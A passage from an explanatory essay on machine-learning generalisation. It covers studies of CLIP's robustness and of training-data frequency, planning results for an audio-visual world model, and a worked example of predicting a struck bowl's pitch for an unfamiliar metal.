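A linear probe could therefore recover something close to the force from the network's inputs and a correct prediction, even if the network has no separate variable for force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues also only speculate that such a network would do better far outside its training data. Repeating the force test of Vafa and colleagues on both networks would be more informative.

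### Were the conditions really new?

A model sometimes does well in supposedly new conditions because its training data already included them. CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than older models trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs. But CLIP's training images come from the web, where sketches are common.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed the training images that most resembled a set of test sketches and retrained CLIP. They removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, until the test sketches were no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. They would have expected about 14 per cent from a model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs. They concluded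 that similar training images were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

A year later, several of the same researchers found a large gap in that argument. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, showed that a similarly pruned training set still contained around 11 million drawings, paintings and other images that were not photographs. Removing sketches of dogs had left sketches of cats. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million images chosen at random from the web collection. On images other than photographs, the model trained only on photographs scored 17.8 per cent and the other scored 39.6 per cent, although the photograph-only model did slightly better on photographs. Replacing 13 million of the photographs in its training set with drawings and similar images raised the score from 17.8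 to 40.8 per cent.

Photographs alone teach a model something about sketches, since 17.8 per cent is far above chance. But familiarity with the style accounts for more than half of what had looked like robustness. Removing copper pans from a sound model's training clips while leaving the brass ones in could likewise make the model look more robust than it is.

How often a concept appears in the training data also matters. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 image–text and image-generating models. Average performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples of a concept grew tenfold, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern remained after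 they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests.

Later studies reached different conclusions about new combinations. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in training. How often each object appeared in training accurately predicted CLIP's performance, which suggests that it can combine familiar parts in new ways.

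Qu and Xie (2025) are less optimistic in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They generated pictures of pairs of objects and measured how often each pair occurred together in training captions, after allowing for how common each object was. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the most unusual 5 per cent of pairs than for the most usual 5 per cent, and using a much larger model only narrowed a gap of 14.8 points to 13.4. They found a similar effect when they pasted a small picture of a second object onto real photographs, which suggests that the gap is not only due to the image generator drawing unusual pairs badly. Extra training on pasted images almost closed the gap for other pasted images but made little difference to the gap for generated ones.

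These findings are compatible, because CLIP can recombine familiar objects but does so less well when the combination is unusual. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training a model on only some kinds of object in a new style can leave it worse at the other kinds in that style than a model trained without the style. A few clips of a new material may therefore help less than expected.

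Similarity and frequency help predict where a model will fail, but they don't show how it gets its right answers. A model with a good causal understanding of impacts could still do better with steel than with magnesium because it would be better at recognising steel.

### Finding the way through a house

Planning is a more practical test because it depends on whether a model's predictions are good enough to act on. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested planning with AVNav-Bench, a set of simulated houses with separate sound for each ear. The test houses do not appear in the training data. The goal is either a picture of a place or the sound of an object. The model predicts the final view or sound for each of many possible sequences of moves, and a planner chooses the sequence whose prediction is closest to the goal.

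The table shows the percentage of goals reached by AVJ-WM, an audio-visual model, and by the best diffusion model in each column. For distant goals, more than nine seconds away, the model plans the whole route once. In the other two columns, it replans every second. The last two rows use the same planner without a model's predictions, ranking plans either at random or by their true distance from the goal.

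| | Distant image | Distant sound | Image 2 seconds away | Other room, 5–10 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVJ-WM | 39.6 | 19.1 | 92.0 | 1.7 |
| Best diffusion model | 26.9 | 5.0 | 96.1 | 1.2 |
| Random comparison | 2.2 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Perfect comparison | 84.8 | 85.7 | 100 | 46.5 |

AVJ-WM clearly outperformed the diffusion models on distant goals, especially with sound, where the diffusion models barely beat a random comparison. Success on an easy version of a task can be a poor predictor of success on a harder one. One diffusion model reached 96.1 per cent of nearby goals, slightly more than AVJ-WM, but at most 26.9 per cent of distant ones. Neither model could get to other rooms.

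Better predictions would help a great deal with goals in other rooms, since the same planner reached 46.5 per cent of them with a perfect comparison. It still missed more than half, so the planner must also cause some of the failures. A system trained by trial and error in the simulator reached 25.2 per cent.

A model can plan well without understanding materials. AVJ-WM scored higher than every other model on the timing of real impacts in IntPhys-X, but only slightly above chance on material. To walk towards a ringing phone, a model needs to predict how the sound changes with distance and direction, but it doesn't need to represent what the phone is made of.

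### A bowl made of an unfamiliar metal

Suppose a sound predictor has learned from clips of steel, aluminium, glass and wood, and someone uses it on a bowl made of a magnesium alloy that looks just like aluminium. The bowl has a radius of 6 cm and a wall 1 mm thick, and it rings at 500 Hz when empty. Steel and aluminium bowls of the same shape would ring at nearly the same pitch, because the stiffer metals are also denser in about the same proportion. Water tells them apart, since the same added mass matters more to a lighter wall. French's formula for struck vessels gives these pitches:

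| Bowl | Density (water = 1) | Empty | Half full | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 7.8 | 500 Hz | 472 Hz | 292 Hz |
| Aluminium | 2.7 | 500 Hz | 431 Hz | 195 Hz |
| Magnesium alloy | 1.8 | 500 Hz | 405 Hz | 164 Hz |

A predictor with good realism scores should produce a convincing metallic ring, but not necessarily at the right pitch. If it has also done well on timing tests, the ring should start when the spoon lands, since the moment of contact doesn't depend on the metal.

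A probe that can read the density of the wall from the predictor's activations adds little evidence. It may have learned to recognise the look of steel and aluminium, and if so, it will give the density of aluminium for the new bowl. Before relying on the probe, researchers would want to check that it works with a moving camera and on metals withheld from its training, and that changing the density inside the model changes the predicted pitch.

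Tests that change one factor at a time are more useful. If adding water lowers the predicted pitch for steel, aluminium and glass, it is reasonable to expect a drop for magnesium too, but the tests don't show how large it will be. If the predictor copies the nearest familiar case, as Kang and colleagues' video models tended to, it will make the full magnesium bowl sound like aluminium, three semitones too high. If steel was the only metal in its training clips, the error grows to ten semitones. Current systems may not even get the direction right, because none of the five in FlatSounds responded reliably to such changes in everyday objects.

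No predictor could work out this bowl's pitch from silent video alone, because the bowl looks just like an aluminium one. A fair test would use the design of *CALIPER*. The predictor would get recordings of taps on the empty and the full bowl, then silent video of a tap on the half-full one, and should produce 405 Hz. If the recordings came from the steel bowl instead, it should produce 472 Hz. A predictor that passed this test with steel, aluminium and glass would deserve some trust with magnesium, because the same rule applies and the recordings contain the information it needs.

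A silicone bowl would be a much bigger change, because silicone hardly rings at all. A predictor that had learned only how water lowers a ringing note would have little basis for predicting its sound. Richens and Everitt's theorem guarantees a causal model only when an agent does well under a very wide range of changes, and three materials that all ring are a narrow range.
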